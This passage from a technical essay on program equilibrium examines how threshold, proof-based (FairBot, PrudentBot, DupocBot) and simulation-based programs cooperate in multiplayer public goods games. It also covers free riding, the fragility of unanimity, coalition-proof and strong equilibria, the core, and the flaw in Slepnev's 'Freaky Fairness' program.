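Some quorum programs contribute if at least q of the submitted programs, including their own, are exact copies of one another. *Evolution of commitment in the spatial Public Goods Game through institutional incentives* (2024) models a similar rule without programs, in which a commitment takes effect only if a threshold number of players have committed, and the players then act according to whether it did. The number of copies doesn't depend on anybody's action, so the outcome of counting them is never ambiguous. But like the clique program, programs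 that count copies don't count a willing partner whose program contains an extra space.

Other quorum programs count contributions, following a rule such as "contribute if at least t of the others do". The players' programs can then differ, even in their thresholds. The difficulty is that each program's action depends on the others' actions, which depend on its own.

### When several outcomes fit the thresholds

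In *Program equilibrium—a program reasoning approach*, Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013) call an outcome coherent if every player's action fits the condition in that player's program. They show that a set of conditions can have zero, one or several coherent outcomes, and that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, so it can be very slow in large games.

Threshold rules are much easier to handle because an extra contribution never makes another player less willing to contribute. We can find the largest consistent set of contributors by starting with all n players and repeatedly removing those whose thresholds the other remaining players don't meet, until no such players remain. This takes at most n rounds.

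If three players contribute only when at least 0, 1 and 2 others do, respectively, then player 1 always contributes. This meets player 2's threshold, and their two contributions meet player 3's, so the only consistent outcome is that all three contribute.

If the thresholds are 1, 1 and 2, full contribution is consistent, but so is no contribution. Players 1 and 2 can't be the only contributors, because together they would meet player 3's threshold and player 3 would contribute too.

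If the thresholds are 1, 1 and 3, player 3 never contributes, because it needs three others to contribute and there are only two. Either players 1 and 2 both contribute or nobody does.

| Thresholds | Consistent sets of contributors | Chosen by proof search | Chosen by simulation that starts with nobody contributing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | All three | All three | All three |
| 1, 1, 2 | All three, or nobody | All three | Nobody |
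| 1, 1, 3 | Players 1 and 2, or nobody | Players 1 and 2 | Nobody |

It also matters whether players count themselves. In a voting example from Van der Hoek and colleagues, some voters say yes if and only if a majority does, and the rest if and only if everybody does. With two voters of the majority type and one of the other, there are three coherent outcomes: everyone votes yes, everyone votes no, or only the first two vote yes. In the last case, the third voter votes no because the vote is not unanimous, but it is not unanimous only because of that voter's own no.

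### What proof search selects

Suppose each program has its own threshold t and contributes if and only if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that at least t of the others contribute. Let S be the largest set of players in which each player's threshold is met by the other members. S is unique because the union of two sets with this property also has it.

If it is provable that everyone in S contributes, then it is also provable, for each member of S, that enough others contribute, so each member contributes. By Löb's theorem, everyone in S therefore contributes. If PA is sound, nobody outside S contributes. Each contributor has a proof that enough others contribute, and the proof's conclusion is true. The contributors therefore meet one another's thresholds, so they all belong to S.

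If each program instead contributed unless PA proved that too few others would, the result would be the smallest consistent set of contributors. With thresholds of 1, 1 and 2, nobody would contribute.

The largest set can be worse for its members than a smaller one. In a nine-player public goods game with a multiplier of 2, suppose players 1 and 2 each have a threshold of 1, while the other seven always keep their units. Proof search makes players 1 and 2 contribute, and they get 4/9 each instead of the 1 each would get if neither contributed.

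Bastianello and Ismail's rule for conditional promises treats this case as a disagreement, because players 1 and 2 prefer no contributions while the other seven prefer two, so everyone gets 0. Their variant of the rule instead averages the payoffs of the consistent outcomes, which would give 13/18 to each of players 1 and 2 and 11/9 to each of the others.

Players can also settle on the largest set without proofs if they bind themselves in advance to carry it out. *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues, 2023) proposes a decentralised scheme of this kind for countries. Each country passes a law stating how much it will cut emissions for any cuts by the others, and the laws then bind all countries to the largest combination of cuts that fits every law. Heitzig and colleagues note that the resulting equilibria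 can be read as program equilibria.

### What simulation selects

For programs that simulate one another, the outcome depends on what they do when the simulation stops. The grounded programs that Cooper and colleagues study cooperate then. If the programs share random numbers and each applies its threshold to the most recent simulated round, starting with everyone contributing in the innermost round makes the set of contributors shrink from round to round until it reaches the largest consistent set, while starting with nobody contributing makes it grow until it reaches the smallest consistent set.

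Contributions can take several rounds to spread. If players 1, 2 and 3 have thresholds of 0, 1 and 2 and nobody contributes in the innermost round, player 1 contributes in the next round, player 2 joins in the round after that, and player 3 joins one round later. If ε is 0.01, there is a 97% probability that at least three simulated rounds precede the real game, which is enough for all three players to contribute in it.

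If the programs have different defaults, they may not settle on a consistent outcome. Suppose the thresholds are 1, 1 and 2, and only player 1 contributes in the innermost round. In the next round, player 2 contributes because player 1 did, and player 1 stops because no one else contributed. The two keep alternating in this way, so the real game has only one contributor, who gets 2/3.

Sociologists encountered the same selection problem in crowds. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined 100 people in a square, each of whom will riot once a certain number of others, their threshold, are rioting. If the thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 starts, the person with threshold 1 joins in, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 has threshold 2 instead, only the first person riots.

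*Notes for a history of the critical mass model* explains that Thomas Schelling, working on similar models at about the same time, looked for all the equilibria, whereas Granovetter looked for the one that a crowd reaches when it starts with nobody acting, which is the equilibrium with the fewest people acting. Proof-based programs with these thresholds would all act in both crowds, since 99 others are enough to meet anyone's threshold.

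Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, state the condition for a cascade to reach everyone: for every number L from 0 to N − 1, more than L of the N people must have a threshold of L or less. Proof search needs this to hold only for L = N − 1, which means that nobody's threshold exceeds N − 1. Macy and Evtushenko also found that letting people occasionally act below their threshold, or fail to act above it, removed most of the unpredictability and made cascades more reliable, because sooner or later somebody acted early where the cascade would otherwise have stalled. Simulating programs could use the same kind of randomness, but they would then make some contributions that nobody reciprocates.

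### A lower quorum invites free riders

Suppose the players in the three-player public goods game with a multiplier of 2 submit programs that count texts. Each player gets 2 if all three take part. If one player drops out and keeps their unit, the outcome depends on the quorum.

| Quorum | Dropout gets | Each of the other two gets |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 1 | 1 |
| Two | 7/3 | 4/3 |

Dropping out lowers a player's payoff by 1 when the quorum is three but raises it by 1/3 when the quorum is two, so full participation isn't an equilibrium with a quorum of two. Two contributors and one free rider are stable in that case. A contributor who left would bring the number of contributors below the quorum and get 1 instead of 4/3, and the free rider would get 2 instead of 7/3 by contributing.

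If k of n players contribute and the multiplier is m, each contributor gets km/n. This is more than the 1 each would get if nobody contributed when k exceeds n/m. With nine players and a multiplier of 2, at least five must contribute for contributors to be better off. A quorum of five gives each contributor 10/9 and each of the four free riders 19/9. The group's total is then 14, compared with 18 if everyone contributes.

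Any quorum below n becomes the number of contributors, although it is meant as a minimum. If more players take part than the quorum requires, each of them can leave without stopping the others, and gains 1 − m/n by doing so. If exactly the required number take part, and that number exceeds n/m, nobody gains by leaving.

Palfrey and Rosenthal found the same pattern in threshold games, where the good requires a fixed number of contributors. *Reciprocity Networks and the Participation Problem* (Dufwenberg and Patel, 2015) restates this result using strict equilibria, in which anyone who deviates is worse off. With refunds, the only strict equilibria are those in which exactly the required number contribute. The outcome in which nobody contributes is no longer a strict equilibrium, because a player loses nothing by offering to contribute alone. A quorum program has the same effect as a refund,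 since it keeps its unit if it finds too few partners.

Refunds don't determine who contributes. In an example from Dufwenberg and Patel, a boss emails the staff asking for exactly two union representatives. Everyone wants the posts filled, but would prefer that colleagues fill them. Dufwenberg and Patel show that a preference for returning kindness can determine who volunteers if any surplus volunteers share the work. In one of their three-player examples, two people feel strongly about returning each other's kindness, and the only strict equilibrium is for those two to volunteer.

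Reischmann and Oechssler (2018), in *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings*, let people send messages of the form "I will contribute if at least k people do in total". Some messages carry no risk of exploitation. In the three-player example, anyone who asks for at least two contributors is guaranteed a payoff of at least 1. Reischmann and Oechssler prove that if people choose only such safe messages and keep switching to better ones, every stable outcome is Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody could gain without someone else losing. This doesn't rule out free riding, because an outcome with two contributors and one free rider is also Pareto efficient. Moving from there to full contribution would lower the free rider's payoff by 1/3.

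### Can the others refuse to go ahead?

A quorum of three deters player 3 from dropping out only because players 1 and 2 have committed to accepting a payoff of 1 instead of 4/3 if player 3 does so. If they could rewrite their programs after seeing player 3 refuse to contribute, they would lower the quorum to two. Player 3, expecting this, could then refuse.

Dixit and Olson (1997) raised this problem for agreements in general in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* According to the Coase theorem, people reach efficient outcomes if they can make voluntary agreements and enforce them at no cost. Dixit and Olson argue that an agreement is fully voluntary only if people first decide separately whether to take part, and only those who do then bargain. In their public goods model, the results range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but even very small transaction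 costs eliminate the efficient equilibrium. They conclude that some coercion may be needed, and outline a form of it that restores efficiency.

Suppose the players in the three-player public goods game can't agree on who will stay out, so each joins with probability p. Those who join contribute if there are at least two of them. Compared with staying out, a player who joins gains 1/3 if exactly one other player joins and loses 1/3 if both others do. Players are therefore indifferent between joining and staying out when 2p(1 − p) = p², which gives p = 2/3. At least two players then join with probability 74%, and all three join with probability 30%.

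With nine players and the same multiplier, a player gains only 1/9 by joining if exactly four others join, and loses 7/9 if more than four do. Each player then joins with probability 14%, and the group reaches the five contributors it needs with probability 0.4%. Healy (2007), in *Equilibrium Participation in Public Good Economies*, reports the same tendency in Dixit and Olson's model, where larger groups are less likely to reach an efficient outcome when players join at random.

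People seem to do better than Dixit and Olson predicted. In Hong and Lim's (2016) experiment with the two-stage game, groups fell short of full efficiency, but by less than predicted, particularly when the groups were larger. Letting participants talk beforehand made little difference.

Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011), in *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, extended the problem to club goods, such as a private road, from which the owners can exclude others. A person can still be tempted to stay out, because they can let others pay for the good and negotiate access afterwards. Ellingsen and Paltseva give examples in which the only equilibrium is inefficient, even without transaction costs.

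Players in a program game can avoid the problem if they submit their programs at the same time and can't change them. If player 3 could publish "always keep" first, the other two would do best to submit programs with a quorum of two.

### Unanimity is fragile

Setting the quorum at the whole group deters free riders, but if even one program fails, for example because it contains a typing error or runs out of time, nobody contributes. If each program fails independently with probability 5%, all of them work with probability 86% in a group of three, 60% in a group of ten and 0.6% in a group of 100.

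A lower quorum can still be met when some programs fail, but free riders use up most of that margin. With 100 players, a multiplier of 2 and programs that require 90 working programs, counting themselves, the group reaches the quorum with probability 99% if everyone takes part. A player who takes part gains 0.8 if exactly 89 others have working programs, and loses 0.98 if 90 or more do. *Blockchain Participation Games with Upfront Contribution Commitment* (2026) uses the same test in a model where players commit in advance and a random selection decides whose contributions count. In that model, a selected contributor is pivotal when the number of other selected contributors is exactly one short of the threshold.

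When all 100 players take part, one player's participation rarely decides whether the group reaches its quorum, so a player does better by leaving. Players continue to gain by leaving until 92 remain, at which point the group has only a 16% chance of reaching its quorum.

### Nested and graded thresholds

If the players have different thresholds, some of them might keep contributing after another player's program fails. With nested thresholds of 0, 1 and 2, players 1 and 2 still contribute if player 3's program fails. But if player 2's program fails, player 1 contributes alone and gets 2/3, and if player 1's fails, nobody contributes. Player 3 can also drop out on purpose and get 7/3, because the player with the highest threshold can always leave without changing whether the others contribute.

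Graded thresholds work better. Suppose units are divisible, and each program contributes its whole unit if all three texts match, two-thirds of it if two match, and nothing otherwise. If one player drops out, the other two get 11/9 each, more than the 1 they would get under unanimity. The player who drops out gets 17/9, which is less than 2, so full contribution is still an equilibrium. If units can't be divided, two matching programs can each contribute with probability 2/3, and the average payoffs are the same.

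Conditional laws like those Heitzig and colleagues propose can be graded too. In their example, country A offers to cut one gigatonne of carbon for every two cut worldwide, up to ten. Countries B, C and D offer eight each if the worldwide total reaches 30. The total is 34, so all four offers take effect. But A could cap its offer at six without losing the others' cuts, because the total would still be 30. If D withdrew, the others could reach at most 26, and all the cuts would lapse. With smoother offers, a small reduction by one country would lead to small reductions by the others, and a country in recession could scale back without ending the agreement. The mechanism in Reischmann's *The Conditional Contribution Mechanism for the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) likewise lets people make their contributions depend on the total.

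How much a graded rule helps depends on the size of the group and on the multiplier. Suppose each program contributes y(w) when w programs match and work. A player who leaves saves y(w) and loses m/n of the fall in total contributions. Leaving therefore doesn't pay if

(m/n) × (w × y(w) − (w − 1) × y(w − 1)) ≥ y(w),

which is the same as

y(w − 1) ≤ y(w) × (w − n/m)/(w − 1).

For three players and a multiplier of 2, this allows the remaining two to contribute up to 3/4 of a unit each after one drops out. For 100 players and the same multiplier, each remaining program's contribution must roughly halve with every dropout or failure. About five programs fail on average, and after five failures the others can contribute only 3% of a unit each. Averaged over the possible numbers of failures, a working program contributes about 8% of its unit, compared with 0.6% under unanimity. With 100 players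 and a multiplier of 20, the remaining programs could still contribute 81% of a unit each after five failures.

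## When three or more different programs meet

People who write their programs separately may choose different kinds of tests as well as different thresholds. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) points out that research on program games has mostly studied equilibria, not what happens when players fail to coordinate on one. When a group contains several kinds of program, the results for each pair aren't enough to predict what the group will do.

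### Cooperation is not transitive

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates. PrudentBot, which Barasz and colleagues designed to exploit such programs, cooperates in the two-player prisoner's dilemma if it finds two proofs:

- a proof in PA that the other program cooperates with PrudentBot
- a proof in PA+1 that the other program would defect against DefectBot, which always defects.

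FairBot passes both tests, so it and PrudentBot cooperate. CooperateBot fails the DefectBot test, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot therefore cooperates with each of the other two programs, but those two don't cooperate with each other.

PrudentBot needs to test how its opponent acts towards a third program, DefectBot. A program that considers only how its opponent acts towards it can't distinguish a FairBot that provably cooperates from CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues prove that any such program that provably cooperates with FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot. If the DefectBot test used only PA, which can't prove that a proof search fails, PrudentBot would no longer cooperate with a copy of itself.

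*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* suggested replacing DefectBot with two hypothetical questions: what the opponent would do given a proof that I cooperate, and what it would do given a proof that I defect. But this version couldn't be shown to cooperate even with FairBot, because the consistency assumption was also needed inside the hypothetical.

Programs can disagree about partners in many other ways. Barasz and colleagues note that if two proof-based programs ever behave differently, some third program cooperates with one and defects against the other. For example, a program that cooperates only with those that provably cooperate with CooperateBot would accept FairBot and reject PrudentBot. They doubt that anyone would meet such contrived programs in practice, but simpler ones also disagree. Duclaux and colleagues give the outcomes for every pair in a set of eight programs.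 Of the 56 possible trios, all three pairs cooperate in only two, while exactly two of the three pairs cooperate in ten. (The ten would become 17 if an open question about proof lengths, which affects two of the pairs, had the opposite answer to the one they assume.)

### One action for the whole group

These disagreements do little harm if a program can treat each partner separately. Suppose FairBot, PrudentBot and CooperateBot play the public goods game in pairs, with a multiplier of 1.5. FairBot gets 1.5 from each game, or 3 in total. PrudentBot gets 1.5 with FairBot and 1.75 by exploiting CooperateBot, for a total of 3.25. CooperateBot gets 2.25 in total.

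In a three-player public goods game, each program chooses a single action that affects both of the others, so PrudentBot can't withhold its unit from CooperateBot without also withholding it from FairBot.

Barasz and colleagues prove their results about PrudentBot for two players and list larger games as an open problem. The three-player results below extend their definitions and follow from Löb's theorem, but have not been published.

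The most direct extension is a PrudentBot that contributes if both PA proves that all the others contribute and PA+1 proves that every other member would keep its unit if DefectBot took PrudentBot's place. Suppose it plays with a group FairBot and CooperateBot, and the multiplier is 2. CooperateBot would still contribute if DefectBot replaced PrudentBot, so PrudentBot keeps its unit. FairBot therefore has no proof that everyone else contributes, and keeps its unit too. CooperateBot contributes alone and gets 2/3, while the other two get 5/3 each. Each would have got 2 if all three had contributed.

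PrudentBot saves 1/3 by keeping its unit but loses 2/3 because FairBot withdraws. Its player would do better to submit a second FairBot, since two FairBots and a CooperateBot all contribute. PrudentBot, FairBot and CooperateBot are therefore not an equilibrium.

The test is too strict because a single punisher makes defection unprofitable in this game. Suppose PrudentBot instead requires only that at least one other member would keep its unit if DefectBot took PrudentBot's place. Let E again be the statement that all three contribute.

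1. Alongside DefectBot, FairBot would contribute only if PA proved that DefectBot contributes. PA proves the opposite, so PA+1 can rule this out. FairBot would therefore keep its unit, and PrudentBot's test succeeds.
2. PA can verify that the test succeeds, because the proof in PA+1 is a finite text that it can check.
3. If E is provable, FairBot and PrudentBot both have the proofs they need to contribute, and CooperateBot contributes anyway. So ⊢ □E → E.
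4. By Löb's theorem, ⊢ E.

All three players get 2, and none would gain by switching programs. A player who replaced FairBot or PrudentBot with DefectBot would get 5/3, and one who replaced CooperateBot with DefectBot would get 1.

The relaxed PrudentBot still exploits a group in which nobody would punish it, as its payoffs show.

| The other two programs | PrudentBot's payoff if every member must punish | PrudentBot's payoff if one member must punish |
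|---|---|---|
| FairBot and FairBot | 2 | 2 |
| FairBot and CooperateBot | 5/3 | 2 |
| An identical PrudentBot and CooperateBot | 5/3 | 2 |
| CooperateBot and CooperateBot | 7/3 | 7/3 |
| FairBot and DefectBot | 1 | 1 |

The number of punishers needed to deter defection depends on the number of players, n, and the multiplier, m. A player gains nothing by defecting if at least n/m − 1 others withdraw in response, so the nine-player game needs four punishers. If PrudentBot plays that game with four FairBots and four CooperateBots, everyone contributes and gets 2. With three FairBots and five CooperateBots, PrudentBot keeps its unit and the FairBots follow, so these four programs get 19/9 each and the CooperateBots get 10/9 each.

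There is a case for the stricter test, though. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, suggest that PrudentBots could drive CooperateBots out of a population, which would make it harder for DefectBots to survive. In the three-player example, the stricter PrudentBot gives CooperateBot's player a reason to switch to FairBot, because switching would raise their payoff from 2/3 to 2, whereas with the relaxed PrudentBot they already get 2 without switching.

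Barasz and colleagues also defend exploiting CooperateBot as such, because many things behave like it without having interests we care about. For example, a cold virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, but it doesn't, whatever the host does. Nobody would infect their friends to benefit the virus in return.

### Two versions of one clique program

Clique programs reject even programs written to reach the same outcome. In Tennenholtz's version for n players, each program checks the others in numerical order and punishes the first player whose program text differs from its own. If two of three players submit one version of the program and the third submits another, the third player's program also punishes, treating the other two players as the deviators.

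Suppose players 1 and 2 submit the same program and player 3 submits a copy with an extra space. Players 1 and 2 punish player 3, and player 3 punishes player 1, so in the public goods game all three keep their units and get 1 each.

In the game with fines, it matters whom each program punishes. Full cooperation would give everyone 6. Players 2 and 3 can punish only by defecting, which gives the defector 5 more and each of the others 3 less. Player 1 can punish only by moving 3 units from player 2 to player 3 or from player 3 to player 2.

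| Players whose texts match | Player 1 punishes | Player 2 punishes | Player 3 punishes | Payoffs of players 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0, 11, 5 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0, 5, 11 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0, 5, 11 |
| None | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0, 5, 11 |

Player 1 gets nothing in every case, even when player 1's text matches another player's. One of the others gets 11, almost twice the payoff from full cooperation, only because of the order in which the programs make their comparisons.

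A clique program could instead accept any text on a list. Barasz and colleagues consider this a brittle solution, since someone has to decide in advance who belongs on the list, and the programs on it must cooperate in return. In groups, a program with a list can also end up contributing alone. Suppose program A accepts A and B, program B accepts all three, and program C accepts B and C. In two-player games, B cooperates with A and with C, and neither exploits it. But if all three play the public goods game and each contributes only if it accepts both of the others, A and C reject each other and keep their units. B accepts both and contributes alone, for a payoff of 2/3. A group FairBot in B's place would keep its unit, because it requires proof of what the others do in this group.

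### Which robust programs are compatible

Some programs can cooperate even though they use entirely different methods. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared four types:

- FairBot
- CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the other program's
- PrudentBot, with a modified test
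- the grounded simulation program.

Oesterheld proves that any two of these programs cooperate and form an equilibrium if the simulation program's probability ε of cooperating immediately is above 0 and at most 2/3, and if PrudentBot's test isn't too strict. The clique program isn't compatible with any of them.

FairBot and the grounded simulation program cooperate with each other. The simulation program either cooperates at once or copies FairBot's action, so it cooperates if FairBot does. If it is provable that the simulation program cooperates, then FairBot cooperates, and so the simulation program does too. By Löb's theorem, both therefore cooperate, as they would if FairBot were playing against a copy of itself.

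The original PrudentBot would defect against the grounded program because that program cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Oesterheld's modified version requires proof only that the other program would defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The two programs cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε, which is 0.99 when ε is 0.01. If θ is higher, PrudentBot defects, and the grounded program still cooperates with probability ε.

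The theorem covers only two players, but the argument extends to groups in the public goods game. Suppose FairBot and the relaxed PrudentBot play with a grounded program that contributes with probability ε and otherwise copies one of the other two at random. If it is provable that everyone contributes, FairBot contributes. PrudentBot also contributes, because FairBot would punish DefectBot. The grounded program then has only contributions to copy, so it contributes as well. By Löb's theorem, all three contribute.

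PrudentBot doesn't need a lower θ in this group, because FairBot would certainly keep its unit alongside DefectBot, and one punisher is enough. A PrudentBot that required every member to punish would still need a θ of at most 1 − ε. If several members submit grounded programs, PA must also be able to prove that their simulations of one another end with probability 1. Oesterheld's two-player proofs don't need this result.

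### DupocBot and CupodBot

Critch and colleagues study FairBots that search only for proofs of up to k characters. They call such a program DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), and Duclaux and colleagues call it DupocBot. Its counterpart, CupodBot, cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection, so it never defects against a cooperator.

If k is large enough, two DupocBots cooperate and two CupodBots defect. These outcomes are hard to predict. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and faculty what two DupocBots would do, around 95% wrongly guessed that the proof searches would fail and both would defect.

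Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, but they couldn't prove it. A symmetry argument supports the conjecture but is incomplete. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, which suggests that they take opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it would have to be the one that defects. However, the swap leaves the proof checker unchanged, so a short proof about cooperation might have no equally short counterpart about defection.

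In November 2026, Duclaux and colleagues closed this gap by constructing a proof system that treats the two actions alike. Its axioms state that one action has the code 0 and the other the code 1, but not which is which, and they refer to programs in a way that still works when the actions are swapped. Swapping the actions throughout a proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length. As a result, a program and its mirror image always take opposite actions, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates for every value of k. The proof assistant Lean has checked the result. It applies to two players and to this proof system, whereas the original question did not specify a system.

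A simpler argument works if proofs can have any length, and it also applies to groups. Suppose a group CupodBot contributes unless PA proves that another member keeps its unit. To prove that CupodBot contributes, PA would have to prove that no such proof exists, and so prove its own consistency. PA can't do this if it is consistent, so a FairBot in the same group never finds the proof it needs and keeps its unit. CupodBot contributes because PA also can't prove that FairBot's search fails.

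Two FairBots and a CupodBot thus get 5/3, 5/3 and 2/3 in the three-player public goods game. If CooperateBot took CupodBot's place, all three players would get 2. CupodBot also contributes, but its contribution can't be proved in advance, which lowers the FairBots' payoffs as well as its own. In a group of FairBot, CooperateBot and CupodBot, FairBot free-rides on the other two and gets 7/3, although its rule was not designed to exploit anyone.

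The same difficulty affects PrudentBot when proofs have limited length. To cooperate with DupocBot, it must prove within k characters that DupocBot's search of up to k characters fails against DefectBot. With unlimited proofs, PrudentBot can use the stronger system PA+1 for this. Duclaux and colleagues show that with limited proofs, the outcome depends on the open problem of how long a proof must be to show that the system contains no contradiction of up to a given length. PrudentBot cooperates with DupocBot and with its own copy if the required proof fits within the limit, and defects against both if it doesn't.

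The three-player example with FairBot and CooperateBot depends on the same kind of proof. If the proof doesn't fit within the limit, even the relaxed PrudentBot keeps its unit, as does FairBot, and each gets 5/3 instead of 2.

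## Deviations by coalitions

In a program equilibrium, no single player gains by switching programs, but players who talk before submitting might switch together. In 1959, Robert Aumann proposed a stricter standard called strong equilibrium, in which no group of players can all gain by changing their strategies together while the other players keep theirs. Game theorists call any group of players a coalition, even if it has only one member or includes everyone.

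Many games have no strong equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, but both players gain if they switch to cooperation together. Moreno and Wooders (1996), in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*, consider Aumann's standard too strict, because after this switch either player would gain by defecting again. Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987) proposed coalition-proof equilibrium, which has to withstand only self-enforcing deviations. A coalition's deviation is self-enforcing if no smaller group within the coalition can gain by a further self-enforcing deviation. A single player's deviation is always self-enforcing. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is therefore coalition-proof, and so is the outcome of the public goods game in which nobody contributes.

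Some games don't have a coalition-proof equilibrium either. Moreno and Wooders' example is a version of the earlier game with two punishers and a target. The target pays each punisher a penny when they succeed in punishing it, and otherwise each punisher pays the target a penny. The punishers lose money on average in every Nash equilibrium, and they can always do better by coordinating. If the punishers share a coin toss and the target tosses a separate coin, everyone gets 0 on average and no coalition can gain.

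### Unanimity withstands every coalition

Programs can create strong equilibria in games that otherwise have none. In the three-player public goods game with a multiplier of 2, suppose each player submits a clique program that contributes only if all three texts match. Everyone then contributes and gets 2. If two players switch programs, the third keeps its unit instead of contributing it. Neither deviator can then get more than 5/3, so both lose. The three players can't all gain by switching together, because their total payoff is already 6, the maximum.

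The same holds for any number of players n and any multiplier m between 1 and n. If a coalition of s players deviates and everyone else withholds, its members get on average at most the larger of 1 and ms/n. Both are less than the m that each member gets when everyone contributes fully.

Three group FairBots also form a strong equilibrium. If two players switch programs, the remaining FairBot contributes only if it can prove that both contribute, in which case everyone gets 2 as before.

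A strong equilibrium can be unequal. For example, players 1 and 2 can submit programs with a quorum of two while player 3 free-rides, which gives payoffs of 4/3, 4/3 and 7/3. Player 3 can't get more than 7/3 in this game, and players 1 and 2 can't both get more than 4/3 while player 3 keeps its unit, so no coalition can make all its members better off. If the players can pay one another, however, players 1 and 2 could compensate player 3 for joining them and still gain, because full contribution would raise the total from 5 to 6.

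### Three pirates and ten coins

Programs can't always help. In *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner’s dilemma*, Mennen describes three pirates who have to divide ten gold coins. Each proposes a division. If at least two proposals match, the pirates carry out that division. Otherwise, they throw the coins overboard.

Every division is an ordinary equilibrium of this game. If all three pirates propose it, no single pirate can change the result, because the other two proposals still match. But no division is a strong equilibrium. The pirates share at most ten coins, and each pirate belongs to two of the three possible pairs, so the pairs' totals add up to at most 20. Some pair therefore gets at most 6⅔ coins. By making the same proposal, that pair can take all ten and split them so that both members are better off, even if coins can't be divided.

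The argument still works if the pirates submit programs. The two deviators can submit programs that ignore their input and always propose the new division, which takes effect whatever the third program does. Mennen found the example somewhat unfair as a test of programs, because forming alliances against a third party is harder to prevent than a failure to coordinate on something everyone prefers. This was one reason Mennen asked only for equilibria that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off.

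Peleg and Procaccia, in *Mediators and Truthful Voting*, describe a similar problem in elections. Five voters choose among four alternatives, and the one with the most votes wins. If everyone votes for their favourite, alternative a wins with two votes, although the other three voters all rank it last. If those three all vote for b, the two supporters of a can't prevent b from winning.

### When outsiders can deter a coalition

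An agreement is a strong equilibrium if, for every coalition, the outsiders' programs can respond in a way that prevents at least one of its members from gaining. When everyone deviates together, there are no outsiders, so there must also be no outcome that all players prefer to the agreement.

Programs that compare texts need a separate response for each coalition, except the one that includes everybody. With n players, that is 2ⁿ − 2 responses, or 6 for three players and 510 for nine. In the public goods game, however, keeping the unit is the right response to every such coalition.

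If players can pay one another, the outsiders must limit the coalition's total payoff. Stopping one member from gaining is not enough, because the others can compensate that member. A coalition's security value is the highest total payoff it can guarantee its members, whatever the outsiders do.

| Coalition | Security value in the public goods game | Security value in the ten-coin game |
|---|---|---|
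| One player | 1 | 0 |
| Two players | 8/3 | 10 |
| All three players | 6 | 10 |

An agreement can withstand every coalition only if each coalition receives at least its security value. The core is the set of payoffs that meet this condition and that the whole group can achieve. In the public goods game, the core contains every division of the total of 6 in which each player gets between 1 and 10/3, including an equal split. In the ten-coin game, the core is empty, because the payoffs of the three pairs would have to add up to at least 30 coins but can add up to only 20.

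### Responding to what the deviators do

It also matters whether the outsiders' programs can respond to the deviators' actions or only to their identities. In the three-player game with fines, player 2 or 3 gains 5 by defecting and lowers each other player's payoff by 3. If both defect, they get 8 each before any fine, compared with 6 from full cooperation. If player 1's program then moves 3 units from player 2 to player 3, player 2 gets only 5 and has no reason to join the deviation.

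But if player 1's program always responds to this pair by fining player 2, the pair could agree that player 2 always defects and player 3 defects with probability 1/3. On average, player 2 then gets 7 and player 3 gets 7⅔, so both gain. Player 1's program can't prevent every such plan with a fixed response, even one that chooses at random whom to fine.

A program that can work out how often the others will defect can always deter them. If player 2 defects with probability p and player 3 with probability q, fining player 2 fails only if 5p − 3q > 3, and fining player 3 fails only if 5q − 3p > 3. At least one fine must work, because adding the two conditions gives 2(p + q) > 6, which is impossible when p and q are at most 1. But if players 2 and 3 could pay each other, neither fine would help, because fines only move money within the pair.

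Peleg and Procaccia study the same distinction in voting, where a trusted mediator responds on behalf of the voters who haven't deviated. A simple mediator knows only who deviated, while an informed mediator also knows how the deviators voted. The stable outcomes with a simple mediator form the β-core, in which a coalition may choose its actions after seeing the punishment. With an informed mediator, they form the α-core, in which the coalition must choose first. The α-core is at least as large as the β-core, since moving first makes it harder for a coalition to gain.

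Programs that compare texts resemble simple mediators, while programs that simulate other programs or prove things about them are closer to informed mediators. The analogy is imperfect because the deviators' programs can also analyse the programs meant to punish them.

### Freaky Fairness

Slepnev tried to design one program that would withstand every coalition in any game where players can pay one another. The program in *Freaky Fairness* (2009) has four steps.

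1. Calculate the security value of every coalition.
2. Classify the other players as friends if their programs are exact copies of this one, and as enemies otherwise.
3. If there are no enemies, play your part in the outcome with the highest total payoff, then make payments so that all players end with their Shapley values.
4. If there are enemies, play your part in holding their combined payoff to its security value.

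The Shapley value is a common measure of a fair share. Suppose the players join a coalition one at a time in a random order. A player's Shapley value is the average amount by which their arrival raises the coalition's security value.

Slepnev reasoned that a deviating coalition would get at most its security value, and that its members' Shapley values would add up to at least as much. The ten-coin game shows that the second claim isn't always true. A pirate adds ten coins if he joins second and none if he joins first or last, so each has a Shapley value of 3⅓. Two pirates would therefore get 6⅔ coins between them by running the program, but could take ten by deviating.

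A reader, benelliott, pointed out the mistake in *Freaky unfairness* (2011) with a game in which three players each nominate someone and anyone with at least two nominations wins $300. The program gives each player $100, but two deviators can take $150 each. The core is empty, so some pair could gain by deviating from any other division of the money too.

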